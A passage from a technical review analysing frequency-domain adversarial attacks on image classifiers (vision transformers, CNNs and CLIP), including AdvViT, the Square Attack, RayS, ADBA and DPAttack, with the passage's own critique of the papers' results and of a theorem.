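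Park and Kim attribute the result to attention, which averages the patches' vectors with positive weights and so smooths out differences between them. In their measurements on ImageNet, attention layers almost always reduced the high-frequency part of the internal feature maps, except early in the network, while the layers between the attention layers increased it. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) argues that a block of attention layers can only act as a low-pass filter. According to the paper, the other components slow the loss of high frequencies but amplify low and high ones equally.

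This explanation is incomplete. After the first step, "frequency" refers to changes from one patch to the next, and a 14 × 14 grid can only represent waves of up to seven cycles across the image. One-pixel stripes are far finer, and the matrix E has already turned them into a shift in each patch's vector. Averaging over patches doesn't remove a shift that all the patches share. The transformer's resistance to fine noise may therefore come as much from the wide filters in E as from attention.

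Transformers also rely less on fine detail in clean photographs. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that removing high frequencies from ImageNet images harms convolutional networks more than transformers. As with the Tiny ImageNet models, though, the frequencies a model relies on in clean images need not be those where perturbations do the most harm.

### Filtering the perturbations an attack finds

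In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) started from adversarial perturbations instead of random noise. They ran 40 steps of PGD on 1,000 ImageNet images, took the DCT of each perturbation, kept only its low or high frequencies and added the result to the image. The table gives accuracy in percent at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. The unfiltered perturbations reduced every model's accuracy to below 2 percent.

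| Model | Pretrained on a larger dataset | Clean images | Low frequencies | High frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Yes | 75.7 | 55.8 | 33.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | Yes | 79.2 | 50.2 | 47.5 |
| ViT-B/16 on ResNet features | Yes | 84.0 | 79.0 | 7.3 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | No | 82.2 | 77.7 | 8.2 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | No | 73.8 | 60.0 | 6.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | No | 82.7 | 76.4 | 6.8 |
| ResNet-50 | No | 77.6 | 59.0 | 3.3 |
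| ResNet-50, extra data | Yes | 81.2 | 71.6 | 2.2 |

The high-frequency parts of the perturbations did more damage than the low-frequency parts on every model, including the transformers. But the low band contains 32 × 32 waves per channel and the high band 192 × 192, which is 36 times as many. On ViT-L/16 the two bands did almost equal damage, so the average low-frequency wave must have contributed far more than the average high-frequency one.

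The most useful comparison is between ViT-B/16 and the version that takes its patches from a ResNet's feature maps, because both were pretrained on the same 14 million images. Adding the convolutional layers reduced accuracy under high-frequency perturbations from 33 to 7 percent and raised it under low-frequency perturbations from 56 to 79 percent. T2T-ViT, which merges neighbouring patches step by step before the main transformer, shows a similar pattern. So does ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network with larger filters and other features borrowed from transformers.

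MLP-Mixer cuts images into the same 16 × 16 patches as ViT-B/16 and mixes them without small convolutional filters, yet its accuracy under high-frequency perturbations was 7 percent. Local convolutions alone therefore don't explain the weakness to high frequencies. Attention might explain the difference from ViT-B/16, but so might pretraining, since the Mixer was trained on ImageNet alone. Extra data didn't make the ResNet-50 more resistant to high frequencies, although it could affect a transformer differently.

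The filters also leave out the waves that carry 86 percent of the energy in the Square Attack's stripes, so the test doesn't measure their effect. The low band contains the other 14 percent. The high band contains none, because it only includes waves with a high frequency along both axes.

*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* filters the whole perturbed image, not just the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, with PGD at 8/255, convolutional networks were nearly as accurate on perturbed images as on clean ones when only the lowest frequencies remained. The paper reports a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points for three transformers under the same filtering. Similar patterns appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet and with three other attacks. Removing high frequencies also blurs the photograph, so the accuracy curves reflect both the model's response to the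 perturbation and its ability to recognise blurred images.

### Attacks on magnitude and phase

PGD changes pixels, which might favour the frequencies where convolutional networks are weakest. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) therefore also attacked an image's Fourier transform, Me^{iφ}, where the magnitude M gives each wave's strength and the phase φ gives its position. Their attacks use gradients to raise the classification loss while keeping the ℓ2 norm of the pixel change small.

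Pixel attacks were the most effective on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, while phase attacks were the most effective on two ViTs and a Swin transformer. The phase attack's perturbations were mainly high-frequency on ResNet-50 and mainly low-frequency on the transformers. Moving a wave's phase by an angle θ changes its Fourier coefficient by

$$\left|Me^{i(\varphi+\theta)}-Me^{i\varphi}\right| = 2M\left|\sin\tfrac{\theta}{2}\right|,$$

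so the attack can make its largest changes where the photograph is strongest, at low frequencies. The transformers' low-frequency spectra may partly reflect this. The ResNet's spectrum is high-frequency in spite of it, so the models clearly differ.

Kim and colleagues then restricted the phase attack to one frequency band. On ViT-B, changing all frequencies was most effective and changing only high frequencies was least effective. On ResNet-50, changing only high frequencies worked better than changing all of them. Since the full range includes every high-frequency change, the optimiser probably found good perturbations more easily in the smaller space.

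The transformers in the main comparison had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and the ResNets had not. The main trends were similar for models pretrained only on the smaller ImageNet-1k. How a model was trained still mattered a good deal. DeiT-S, a transformer that learned partly by imitating a convolutional network, was, like the ResNets, most vulnerable to pixel attacks. The same architecture trained without that teacher was more vulnerable to phase attacks. Pretraining on the larger dataset made ViT-B more robust to stronger perturbations but less robust to very weak ones, with typical pixel changes below about 1.4/255.

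### Low frequencies within each patch: AdvViT

The measurements of transformers suggest searching smooth patterns, but they all use gradients or random noise. Zhou, Shi and Wang (2024), in *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers*, built a label-only attack for transformers called AdvViT. It restricts the perturbation as follows:

1. Cut the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and apply the DCT to each one separately.
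2. Keep only the lowest 3 × 3 frequencies in each patch and colour channel.
3. Multiply each patch's coefficients by a weight that grows with the variance of its pixels, so that most of the perturbation falls on detailed areas, where people are less likely to notice it.

For a 224×224-pixel image, the AdvViT patterns span 5,292 dimensions, 3.5 percent of the total. A whole-image low-frequency subspace with 42 frequencies along each axis has the same number. The AdvViT patterns complete at most one cycle along each axis within a patch, but they can change abruptly at the borders between patches, which adds higher frequencies.

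The attack draws several random perturbations of this form and starts from the one with the shortest boundary distance. It then improves the direction θ with an existing method, Sign-OPT. This method tries small random changes u_j, checks whether each brings the boundary closer, and averages the results:

$$\hat{g}=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\operatorname{sign}\!\big(g(\theta+\mu u_j)-g(\theta)\big)\,u_j .$$

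Here g(θ) is the boundary distance in direction θ, μ is a small step, and the attack moves θ in the direction opposite to ĝ. AdvViT restricts each u_j in the same way as it restricts the starting point. AdvViT+ does the same with Sign-OPT+, an improved version of Sign-OPT.

The table gives the percentage of 100 ImageNet images for which each attack found a perturbation with an ℓ2 length below 5. "Whole-image DCT" is Sign-OPT applied to all the DCT coefficients of the undivided image.

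| Model | Sign-OPT | Whole-image DCT | AdvViT | Sign-OPT+ | AdvViT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67 | 26 | 50 | 67 | 58 |
| VGG-16 | 85 | 42 | 66 | 82 | 75 |
| DeiT-T | 24 | 18 | 67 | 68 | 84 |
| DeiT-S | 11 | 13 | 47 | 45 | 72 |
| DeiT-B | 21 | 16 | 48 | 46 | 60 |
| Swin-T | 22 | 24 | 44 | 53 | 70 |
| Swin-S | 16 | 15 | 33 | 34 | 34 |
| Swin-B | 18 | 13 | 34 | 31 | 50 |

The restriction helped on five of the six transformers with Sign-OPT+ and on all six with Sign-OPT. It reduced success on both convolutional networks, although Guo, Frank and Weinberger had found that whole-image low frequencies saved queries on a ResNet-50. The patch borders or the variance weights may have harmed the attack on those two networks.

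Zhou and colleagues did not compare AdvViT with a search of the same size over the low frequencies of the whole image. Their whole-image DCT attack keeps every frequency. The DCT turns white Gaussian noise into white Gaussian noise, so searching all the coefficients should be nearly equivalent to searching all the pixels. Yet the DCT and pixel attacks differed by 41 percentage points on ResNet-50, which suggests that something else changed between them, such as the start or the step sizes.

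The paper's ablation doesn't show how much of AdvViT+'s gain came from low frequencies, from fewer dimensions or from following the patch grid. The version without the frequency limit has exactly the same results as the whole-image DCT attack. Removing only the variance weights left success rates between 33 and 81 percent on the transformers, so most of the gain came from the other changes.

Zhou and colleagues tested the grid directly in one experiment, on DeiT-T. The median perturbation length was 2.47 with patches of 16 × 16 pixels, 3.05 with 8 × 8 and 3.78 with 20 × 20. They conclude that the attack works best when its patches match the model's. But they kept 3/16 of the frequencies along each axis, which is not a whole number for 8 × 8 or 20 × 20 patches, and the image width of 224 pixels is not a multiple of 20. The Swin results also suggest that an exact match is unnecessary, because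 Swin transformers normally use patches 4 pixels wide.

*Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that also works patch by patch, but not by frequency. It removes noise from the patches where the noise seems least necessary. The result can serve as a starting point for other label-only attacks, but it is not a first guess, because producing it takes queries.

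### Striped starts on transformers

The results most relevant to stripes come from Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*. They ran three score-based attacks on InceptionV3 and a ViT-B/16, using 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images per model, an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. RIBA, their own attack, learns a distribution of perturbations from the scores returned by earlier queries. Their query counts cover only successful attacks.

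| Attack | InceptionV3, median | InceptionV3, average | ViT-B/16, median | ViT-B/16, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 1,021 | 1,567 | 690 | 1,154 |
| Square Attack | 31 | 221 | 102 | 204 |
| RIBA | 66 | 239 | 79 | 311 |

The Square Attack's median was more than three times as high on the transformer, while its average was slightly lower. It had fewer quick successes there and fewer very slow ones. Krone and colleagues conclude that the striped start, which predates vision transformers, doesn't work well on them.

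SimBA needed fewer queries on the transformer than on InceptionV3, so the transformer wasn't harder to attack in general. Some of this difference may come from image size, since InceptionV3 takes 299-pixel images, which have 1.8 times as many values to search. But the Square Attack's median query count was higher on the transformer, so something about the attack's stripes or squares seems to suit InceptionV3 better.

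The experiment can't separate the effect of the striped start from that of the square updates, which were also designed for convolutional networks. By the 102nd query, the attack has tried 101 squares, so a less effective search would also raise the median. The drop in quick successes is consistent with a weak start, but in Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, changing the updates had affected the median far more than changing the start.

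RIBA offers a rough comparison with coarse patterns. On ImageNet, it builds perturbations at 32 × 32 resolution and enlarges them, so each cell covers about 7 × 7 pixels of the transformer's input. Its first five queries are random patterns of this kind. RIBA's median was 23 percent lower than the Square Attack's on ViT-B/16 but more than twice as high on InceptionV3. These medians are consistent with transformers being less sensitive to fine stripes and more sensitive to coarse patterns. However, the two attacks also search in completely different ways, and RIBA's average on ViT-B/16 was 52 percent higher than the Square Attack's.

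No published experiment appears to have replaced the Square Attack's starting stripes with another pattern on a transformer while keeping the squares the same. Running the attack on one transformer with stripes, uniform noise and coarse blocks as starting points would be enough to test Krone and colleagues' explanation. Even the share of images misclassified after the first query would help, because the attack has not yet added any squares.

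The same comparison also seems to be missing for ConvNeXt and vision-language models. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack with a frequency-based start on a ViT and on CLIP, a model that matches images to text, but measured the boundary distances of different starts on a ResNet-50.

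## 2026: starting directions computed from the image itself

A striped or wave-like start is the same kind of pattern for every photograph. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues released DPAttack, a label-only attack whose starting direction depends on the photograph. It draws random noise with roughly the same mix of frequencies as the photograph and keeps only the sign of each value. This takes no queries, and on a ResNet-50 this direction reached the decision boundary much sooner than the starts of earlier label-only attacks.

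### Brightening the whole image

DPAttack builds on two attacks that start from a uniform change in brightness. Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, consider only directions in which every value is +1 or −1, because strong perturbations under an ℓ∞ bound usually push every value to its limit. Their attack searches for the direction with the shortest boundary distance:

1. Start with the all-ones direction, which brightens every pixel equally.
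2. Divide the direction into blocks and reverse the signs in one of them. The first round has one block, the second has two, the third has four, and so on.
3. Query the model at the shortest boundary distance found so far. If the new direction doesn't fool the model there, discard it.
4. Otherwise, find its boundary distance by binary search and continue from this direction.

Since the only block in the first round is the whole image, the first distance the attack measures is that of a uniform darkening.

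*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) keeps the all-ones start but removes most of the binary searches. The attack reverses two blocks separately and tests the two resulting directions at the same strength. If only one fools the model, that direction has the shorter boundary distance, and the attack doesn't need to find the exact distance.

A uniform change in brightness has zero frequency along both axes, the lowest possible, but it is unlikely to reach one particular wrong class. *GuidedRay*, a targeted attack from September 2026, replaces this fixed all-ones direction with varied directions built from reference images.

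### Noise with the image's own variances

DPAttack computes its start as follows:

1. Convert the image from red, green and blue to one brightness channel and two colour channels. Cut each channel into square blocks, for example 8 × 8 pixels, and apply the DCT to each block.
2. For each channel and frequency, calculate how much the coefficient varies from block to block.
3. Draw a random coefficient for every block and frequency from a normal distribution with mean zero and that variance.
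4. Add the random coefficients to the image's own, invert the transform and subtract the original image. Only the noise remains.
5. Replace each value of the noise with +1 or −1 according to its sign.

Guo and colleagues had drawn noise from a fixed block of low-frequency coefficients. DPAttack gives high frequencies little weight if they vary little in the image, but it has no fixed cut-off.

A single row of eight pixels is enough to show the calculation. Suppose their brightness values are 50, 54, 54, 50, 150, 154, 154 and 150, and each block contains two pixels. The DCT of a two-pixel block has two coefficients, the sum and the difference of the pixels, each divided by √2. Across the four blocks, the sum coefficients have a standard deviation of 70.7 and the difference coefficients 2.8. The attack might then draw these values:

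| Pixels in block | Random sum coefficient | Random difference coefficient | Noise | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 54 | 35 | 3 | 26.9, 22.6 | +, + |
| 54, 50 | −90 | 1 | −62.9, −64.3 | −, − |
| 150, 154 | 1 | −4 | −2.1, 3.5 | −, + |
| 154, 150 | 60 | −2 | 41.0, 43.8 | +, + |

Three of the blocks have a uniform sign because the sum coefficients are typically 25 times as large as the difference coefficients. The third block in the row has mixed signs because its sum coefficient is close to zero, as would happen in about one block in 40. If the row had as much variation within blocks as between them, half the blocks would have mixed signs and the start would be white noise.

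For a typical photograph, the starting direction is therefore a coarse mosaic with some finer detail. A random mosaic of uniform 8 × 8 tiles would have about 62 percent of its energy in the r = 1/8 subspace, compared with 12.5 percent for the Square Attack's stripes. The finer detail brings the starting direction's share below 62 percent.

The image determines only the variances. The pattern of light and dark is random and doesn't follow the objects in the photograph. Since most photographs have much more energy at low frequencies, the variances of a different photograph might work almost as well. Liu and colleagues did not report that comparison, so we don't know how much using the image's own statistics improves the starting direction.

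An earlier attack, *SurFree* (2020), computes its search directions from the image's own DCT coefficients. It takes the coefficients in a chosen frequency band, applies a function to their magnitudes, multiplies each result by −1, 0 or 1 at random, and inverts the transform.

### Does the model's sensitivity follow the image's statistics?

Using the image's variances makes sense if models are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in photographs. Liu and colleagues tested this assumption on 1,000 ImageNet images with a procedure similar to the one Yin and colleagues used to make their heat maps. For each channel and frequency of the 8 × 8 DCT, they added random noise to that coefficient in every block, scaled the perturbation to a fixed size, and recorded the model's loss, which rises as the model assigns less probability to the correct class.

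This test doesn't cover smooth waves that extend across the image. Each block gets its own random value, so even noise at the lowest frequency produces a mosaic with hard edges. Liu and colleagues chose blocks on the grounds that networks are usually more vulnerable to such artefacts.

Sensitivity declined unevenly from low to high frequencies on all three models that Liu and colleagues show. They report a strong positive correlation between sensitivity and the variation in clean images for standard models such as ViT-B-32, a transformer with patches 32 pixels wide, and ResNet-50. Their figures support this for ViT-B-32 but not fully for ResNet-50.

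| Channel | ViT-B-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Blue colour difference | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Red colour difference | 0.88 | 0.96 |

ResNet-50's brightness channel shows no sign of a linear relationship (p = 0.80). This is a serious exception, because all the models were much more sensitive to changes in brightness than in colour. Liu and colleagues give the same reason for discounting a correlation of −0.41 in one colour channel of an adversarially trained WideResNet-50, whose brightness channel had a correlation of about 0.7. By the same reasoning, ResNet-50's high colour correlations should count for little.

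An experiment in the appendix also suggests that the image's statistics are not the best guide for attacking ResNet-50. When Liu and colleagues put all the noise into the single frequency that network was most sensitive to, the attack's success rate rose by 8.5 percentage points at 50 queries and 5 points at 500. The same approach lowered the success rate on a ViT by 21 points when the frequency did not come from that model. Using another model's full sensitivity curve lowered it by 8 and 5 points.

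An attacker who knows the target's architecture could therefore choose a better starting direction than one computed from the image's statistics. Without that knowledge, using the image's statistics is safer because it doesn't tie the attack to the frequency that one particular model is most sensitive to.

### What Theorem 3 proves

Liu and colleagues also give a theorem that their starting direction agrees, on average, with the sign of the loss gradient. An attacker who followed that sign exactly would be using the fast gradient sign method.

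The proof compares the noise before the last step, x₀, with a random vector h that stands in for the gradient. The variance of h at each frequency comes from the sensitivity test. If ρᵢ is the correlation between x₀ and h at pixel value i, then

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\,\langle \operatorname{sgn}(x_0),\operatorname{sgn}(h)\rangle=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho_i .$$

This is the arcsine law for normally distributed variables. If every correlation were 0.1, for example, the signs would agree at about 53 percent of the values instead of 50 percent.

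The theorem assumes that the random coefficients of the start are positively correlated, on average, with those of h, and that the signs of h are a good enough substitute for those of the true gradient.

The first assumption doesn't fit the way DPAttack draws its noise. The sensitivity test measures how strongly a model responds at each frequency, but not whether a coefficient should be positive or negative. DPAttack draws each coefficient without information about the gradient, so every pattern is as likely as its opposite. In the eight-pixel example, the attack was equally likely to draw −, −, +, +, +, −, −, −. If the original signs agree with the gradient at 60 percent of the values, the opposite signs agree at 40 percent. The expected alignment with any given gradient is therefore zero, the same as for white noise. The theorem's positive value depends on assuming a correlation that the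 attack cannot produce.

Matching the variances can still help by making the alignment larger in either direction. If a model is most sensitive to coarse patterns, a coarse start will shift its scores more than white noise of the same length would, so an immediate mistake is more likely.

### Distance to the boundary

The start reached the boundary sooner on ResNet-50. The table gives the size of the perturbation when the predicted class changed. Liu and colleagues also tested two other starts of their own, one made of coloured squares and one that alternates between +1 and −1 in segments of equal length.

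| Start | ℓ∞, average | ℓ∞, median | ℓ2, average | ℓ2, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.363 | 0.341 | 49.4 | 46.7 |
| Uniform noise | 0.315 | 0.318 | 49.7 | 48.6 |
| Image of another class | 0.362 | 0.364 | 55.2 | 54.2 |
| RayS (all ones) | 0.518 | 0.533 | 147.8 | 150.1 |
| ADBA (all ones) | 0.354 | 0.339 | 114.9 | 121.2 |
| Coloured squares | 0.091 | 0.083 | 35.1 | 32.1 |
| Alternating segments | 0.108 | 0.072 | 39.3 | 27.2 |
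| Image variances | 0.078 | 0.069 | 28.9 | 26.1 |

Measured by the ℓ∞ norm, Gaussian noise had to be 4.7 times as large as the new start (0.363 versus 0.078). This comparison favours any start made only of signs, because the ℓ∞ norm of Gaussian noise depends only on its largest value. In ℓ2 length, Gaussian noise was 1.7 times as long. An attacker could also replace Gaussian noise with its signs. At the same ℓ2 length of 49.4, these would change each value by about 0.13, which is much closer to the new start's 0.078. The table has no row for random signs, so this estimate is the nearest available comparison.

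A starting perturbation can be too low-frequency. The all-ones start used by RayS did far worse than white noise. On average, its ℓ2 length at the boundary was three times that of Gaussian noise and five times that of the new start. Liu and colleagues found that gradient values are spread roughly evenly around zero, so the positive and negative effects of brightening the whole image mostly cancel. The result also agrees with Yin and colleagues' heat maps, in which ordinary networks were least sensitive to the lowest frequencies.

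ADBA also starts with all ones, yet its distances are shorter than those of RayS. This may be because ADBA's first comparison already reverses half of the values, which leaves a pattern with some contrast.

Of the starts in the table, the alternating segments are the closest to stripes. If the image is stored row by row and each segment is 8 or 16 pixels long, every 224-pixel row contains an even number of segments, so they line up from row to row and form regular vertical stripes. This pattern doesn't depend on the image, but its median distance was within about 4 percent of the new start's under both norms. For a typical image, then, using the photograph's statistics brought little improvement over a fixed pattern. The fixed pattern's average distance was 36 to 38 percent longer, so it must have done much worse on some images.

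### How long the advantage lasts

DPAttack also changes the search by dividing the starting direction into runs of consecutive values with the same sign and flipping whole runs or groups of them. ADBA's search divides the image at fixed points regardless of the starting pattern, so flipping a segment often corrects some signs and spoils others. With blocks 4, 8 and 16 pixels wide, DPAttack's starting direction for an ImageNet input has about 20,000, 11,000 and 6,000 runs respectively.

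The ablations for ViT-B-32 show the effects of the new start and the new search separately. The table gives the percentage of 200 ImageNet images on which each combination succeeded, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05. The new start here includes a second candidate, a low-frequency version of the coloured squares, and the attack continues from whichever candidate is closer to the boundary.

| Query budget | All ones, older search | New start, older search | New start, new search |
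|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| 50 | 17.0 | 29.5 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 35.5 | 44.5 | 44.5 |
| 200 | 52.5 | 58.0 | 64.5 |
| 300 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 74.5 |
| 500 | 75.5 | 77.0 | 85.5 |
| 1,000 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 89.5 |

The new start with the older search was 12.5 percentage points ahead at 50 queries, but its lead had disappeared by 300. The new search made almost no difference during the first 100 queries and accounted for most of the advantage at 500. The early lead also disappeared on a CIFAR-10 VGG-16, where the new start with the older search led by 12.5 points at 50 queries and trailed by 1.5 at 500.

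Liu and colleagues also compared eight starting directions at a single, larger query budget. The numbers for ViT-B-32 match their main results at 500 queries, and the numbers for the adversarially trained WideResNet-50 match those at 1,000.

| Start | ViT, older search | ViT, new search | WideResNet, older search | WideResNet, new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 52.5 | 70.5 | 16.5 | 42.0 |
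| Uniform noise | 62.5 | 72.0 | 18.0 | 43.5 |
| Another image | 76.5 | 76.0 | 36.5 | 43.0 |
| All ones | 75.5 | 75.5 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Alternating segments | 63.5 | 82.5 | 27.5 | 44.0 |
| Coloured squares | 75.5 | 81.5 | 35.0 | 48.0 |
| Image variances | 75.5 | 85.5 | 28.5 | 47.0 |
| Squares or variances, whichever is closer | 77.0 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

On the ViT, the image-variance start tied with the all-ones start under the older search and led it by 10 points under the new one. The all-ones start gained nothing from the new search because it has no pattern for the search to follow. On the WideResNet, the image-variance start was 16.5 points behind under the older search and 2 points ahead under the new one, a lead of only four images.

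A start close to the boundary can therefore be a poor place to begin a search. Andriushchenko and colleagues' results had suggested the same, since random squares, the pattern their search already used, were a worse start than stripes. In DPAttack, by contrast, a search built around the starting pattern worked better. The results may differ because the Square Attack adds new squares at random positions, while DPAttack has to correct the pattern it begins with.

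The choice of structured pattern mattered less than having a search that could use it. On the ViT, the success rates of the three individual patterns were within 4 points of each other under the new search. With 200 images, a success rate near 80 percent typically varies by about 3 points by chance.

### Success with very few queries

On ResNet-50, the difference between starts was largest at the smallest budgets. In the table, the fixed version of DPAttack uses one block size for every image, and the adaptive version chooses a size for each image.

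| Query budget | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack, fixed | DPAttack, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 20.5 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 37.0 | 39.5 |
| 50 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 51.5 | 55.0 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 49.5 | 62.0 | 66.0 |
| 500 | 70.5 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| 1,000 | 89.5 | 93.5 | 95.5 | 97.5 |

The fixed version reached 37 percent at 10 queries and did not improve by 20, so the starting direction alone probably produced almost all of these successes. The attack begins at full strength and repeatedly halves it, so it needs five queries to get below 0.05. An attacker who only needs to stay within the bound could test the starting direction at 0.05 with the first query. On this network, that query might succeed on more than a third of the images. It would succeed on fewer than half, because the median boundary distance is 0.069.

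For the fixed version, Liu and colleagues used the block size with the highest average success rate across budgets, which a real attacker couldn't know in advance. The adaptive version avoids this problem by drawing a start for each candidate size, testing them all at the same strength and dropping those that fail. This takes 15 to 25 queries, so it can't be used with the smallest budgets, and the choice of start now depends on feedback from those queries. Some of the benefit may come from choosing among several random draws. Testing several draws with the same block size would show how much the size matters.

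The best block size differed between models. It was 4 pixels on ViT-B-32, whose patches are 32 pixels wide. This doesn't fit Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that an attack on a transformer works best when its blocks match the model's patches. But success rates changed little with block size, and the two attacks use the blocks differently.

In tests on CLIP with photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, the fixed version succeeded on 21.5 percent of images within 10 queries, while RayS and ADBA succeeded on none. The adaptive version led ADBA by 32 percentage points at 50 queries, and by 67.5 percent to 49.5 percent at 500.

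### Other models and datasets

Liu and colleagues ran ADBA and DPAttack on nine ImageNet models with standard training. The table gives success rates for ADBA and the adaptive version of DPAttack.

| Model | ADBA, 50 queries | DPAttack, 50 queries | ADBA, 500 queries | DPAttack, 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.5 | 55.0 | 87.5 | 92.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 18.0 | 49.5 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
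| InceptionV3 | 14.5 | 48.5 | 85.0 | 87.0 |
| RegNet-X-8GF | 20.5 | 65.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 24.5 | 44.5 | 85.5 | 85.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 4.5 | 18.5 | 72.5 | 68.0 |
| ViT-B-32 | 17.0 | 30.0 | 75.5 | 84.5 |
| SwinV2-T | 10.5 | 18.5 | 52.0 | 67.5 |
| DeiT-B | 4.5 | 18.5 | 49.5 | 62.0 |

On the first five models, all convolutional, DPAttack led ADBA by 20 to 45 points at 50 queries, but the two were within 5 points of each other at 500. On the three transformers at the bottom of the table, DPAttack led by 8 to 14 points at 50 queries and 9 to 16 at 500. The ViT-B-32 ablation suggests that the later gains on transformers come mainly from the search. On ConvNeXt, which is also convolutional, DPAttack had a small early lead, as it did on the transformers, but it was behind ADBA at 500 queries.

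The coarse start worked less well as a first guess on ViT-B-32 than on convolutional networks. Within 10 queries, the fixed version succeeded on 18.5 percent of images for ViT-B-32, against 37 percent for ResNet-50 and 32.5 percent for DenseNet-121. Earlier measurements suggested that transformers are more sensitive to coarse patterns than to fine ones, which could still be true if they are harder to fool than convolutional networks with either kind.

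On CIFAR-10, the new start's advantage over random noise was smaller. At 50 queries, the adaptive version succeeded on 30 percent of images for a VGG-16 and 31 percent for a ResNet-18. HopSkipJump, which starts from random noise, succeeded on 24.5 and 27 percent. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, HopSkipJump reached 6 percent with the same number of queries. The smaller gap on CIFAR-10 is consistent with the earlier finding that low frequencies help less there, though the two attacks also search differently, which may explain part of the gap.

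The advantage was even smaller on adversarially trained models. With 1,000 queries, the adaptive version succeeded on 48.5 percent of images for the ImageNet WideResNet-50 and ADBA on 45 percent. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the figures were 21 and 20 percent. Yin and colleagues had found that perturbations of an adversarially trained model have a spectrum similar to that of natural images. A start with the image's own statistics might therefore have a suitable spectrum for such models, but the attacker still has to find which areas to brighten and which to darken.

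DPAttack also did well under an ℓ2 bound of 5, although Liu and colleagues designed it for ℓ∞ attacks. With 100 queries on ResNet-50, the adaptive version succeeded on 18 percent of images, compared with 8.5 percent for *SurFree* and 9 percent for the best of the other attacks. The starting direction alone could rarely have succeeded, because a perturbation in that direction typically needed a length of 26 to cross the boundary.
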